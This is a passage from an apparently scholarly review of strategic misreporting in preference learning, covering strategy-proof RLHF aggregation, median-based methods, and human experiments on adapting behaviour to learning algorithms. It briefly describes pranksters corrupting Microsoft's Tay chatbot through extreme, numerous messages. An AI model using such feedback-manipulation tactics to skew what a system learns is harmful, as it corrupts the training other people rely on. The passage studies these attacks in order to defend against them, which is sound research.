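Later work on strategic behaviour has mostly studied people who compare a language model's answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that each person has a linear reward and can compare answers as if that reward had different weights. The learner keeps each person's comparisons separate, so this is the infer-first procedure, which can also be manipulated.

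In one example, action a has features (1/2, 1/2) and action b has features (3/4, 0). One person's weights are (1, 0) and the other's are (0, 1). The sum of their true rewards is higher for a, which is worth 1/2 to the first person. If that person pretends to have weights of (1, −1), the sum is higher for b, which is worth 3/4 to them. A similar example shows that maximising the minimum reward instead of the sum does not prevent this.

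One strategic person can greatly reduce the group's total reward. Suppose ten people each get almost 1 from action a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Action b also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh person claims to value this feature ten times as much as each of the others values the features they care about, the learner chooses b, and the total true reward falls from about 10 to 0.01. Limiting the length of each person's weight vector does not prevent this if the limit still allows the exaggeration.

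Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorems to prove that, with k people, a strategy-proof method can achieve at most 1/k of the best total reward in the worst case. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite worth 1, and all share a second choice worth just under 1. Choosing any one person's favourite gives a total of about 1, while the second choice gives nearly 10.

To do better, they consider only environments where policies can set each feature total independently of the others. Their pessimistic median method estimates each person's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over all the medians that the margins allow. In these environments, the ideal policy depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, so with perfect estimates the method holds a majority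 vote on each feature. It is straightforward for the same reason as the majority vote at each pond.

The six-cell grid does not meet this requirement, because the walker can't reach the goal sooner without crossing the grass. Suppose three people's weights for the grass and the goal are (−3, 1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 1.5). The median weights are −2 and 1, so the robot takes the pavement, although the second and third people would rather cross. The third person can make the robot cross by claiming a grass weight of −1, which raises the median grass weight to −1.

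Even in a suitable environment, the guarantee is only approximate when the learner must estimate people's weights. Someone with a weak preference gives noisy answers, so the estimated weight may have the wrong sign. They can make this error less likely by exaggerating the preference. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of answers from each person, provided the comparisons give enough information about every policy the robot might choose.

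Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best average reward as the numbers of people and answers grow. Their proof assumes that the median of many people's weights approaches the mean, which is true when the weights are distributed symmetrically but not when they are skewed. In the earlier choice between A and B, if two-thirds of people have a reward difference of +2 and one-third have −6, the median is +2, which favours A, but the mean is −2/3, which favours B. Adding more people in the same proportions doesn't close this gap.

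The method does not transfer directly to demonstrations, because demonstrators choose which states they visit. A strategic demonstrator might avoid states that would reveal an inconvenient preference. People comparing pairs of answers cannot hide part of the environment this way, because the learner chooses the pairs. The learner also needs to know who supplied which data to take the median across people. It could instead take medians over unlabelled trajectories, but anyone who supplied more trajectories would then have more influence on the result.

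Payments are another way to make honesty worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes auction-like schemes for combining several people's reward models, and older methods that pay people for subjective reports that nobody can verify. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a way to keep selfish workers truthful over many rounds of feedback while the system's average loss shrinks towards zero. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends voting rules that are less open to manipulation than Borda-like averaging, though Gibbard's theorems apply to those rules too. IRL in games, as in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), is a separate subject in which the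 learner infers rewards from agents who act strategically towards one another.

### Do real people behave this way?

There appears to be no published experiment in which people try to steer a reward inferred from their pooled demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues used simulated people, and Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments in the main text of their paper.

The nearest real case may be Tay, although it did not use IRL. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and designed it to learn from users' messages. In less than 24 hours, pranksters trained it to produce racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this to messages that were both extreme and numerous. They argue that it would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. That argument is plausible but untested.

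Experiments show that people change their behaviour when they know that an algorithm is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked 750 people to use a music player. They told half to expect personal recommendations afterwards, and told the other half only that the data would help to learn people's musical tastes. After a warm-up session, participants read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm worked. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time.

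People who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from those who did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour to algorithms in everyday life. Some ignore content they like so that they won't see too much of it later. But each person in this experiment influenced only their own recommendations. A demonstrator in a large pool has less influence over the result and so may have less reason to adapt.

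People will also give up money to influence what an AI system learns. Treiman, Ho and Kool, in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five further studies in which people changed their decisions to teach an AI system the behaviour they wanted. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. People who believed they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money.

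These participants gave up reward during the demonstration to affect what the system would do later, as the best-response model predicts. But they did so to promote fairness, whereas the model's demonstrators seek only their own return. They also continued to give up reward after learning that their decisions no longer trained the AI. A demonstrator who was only calculating the effect on the learner would have stopped.
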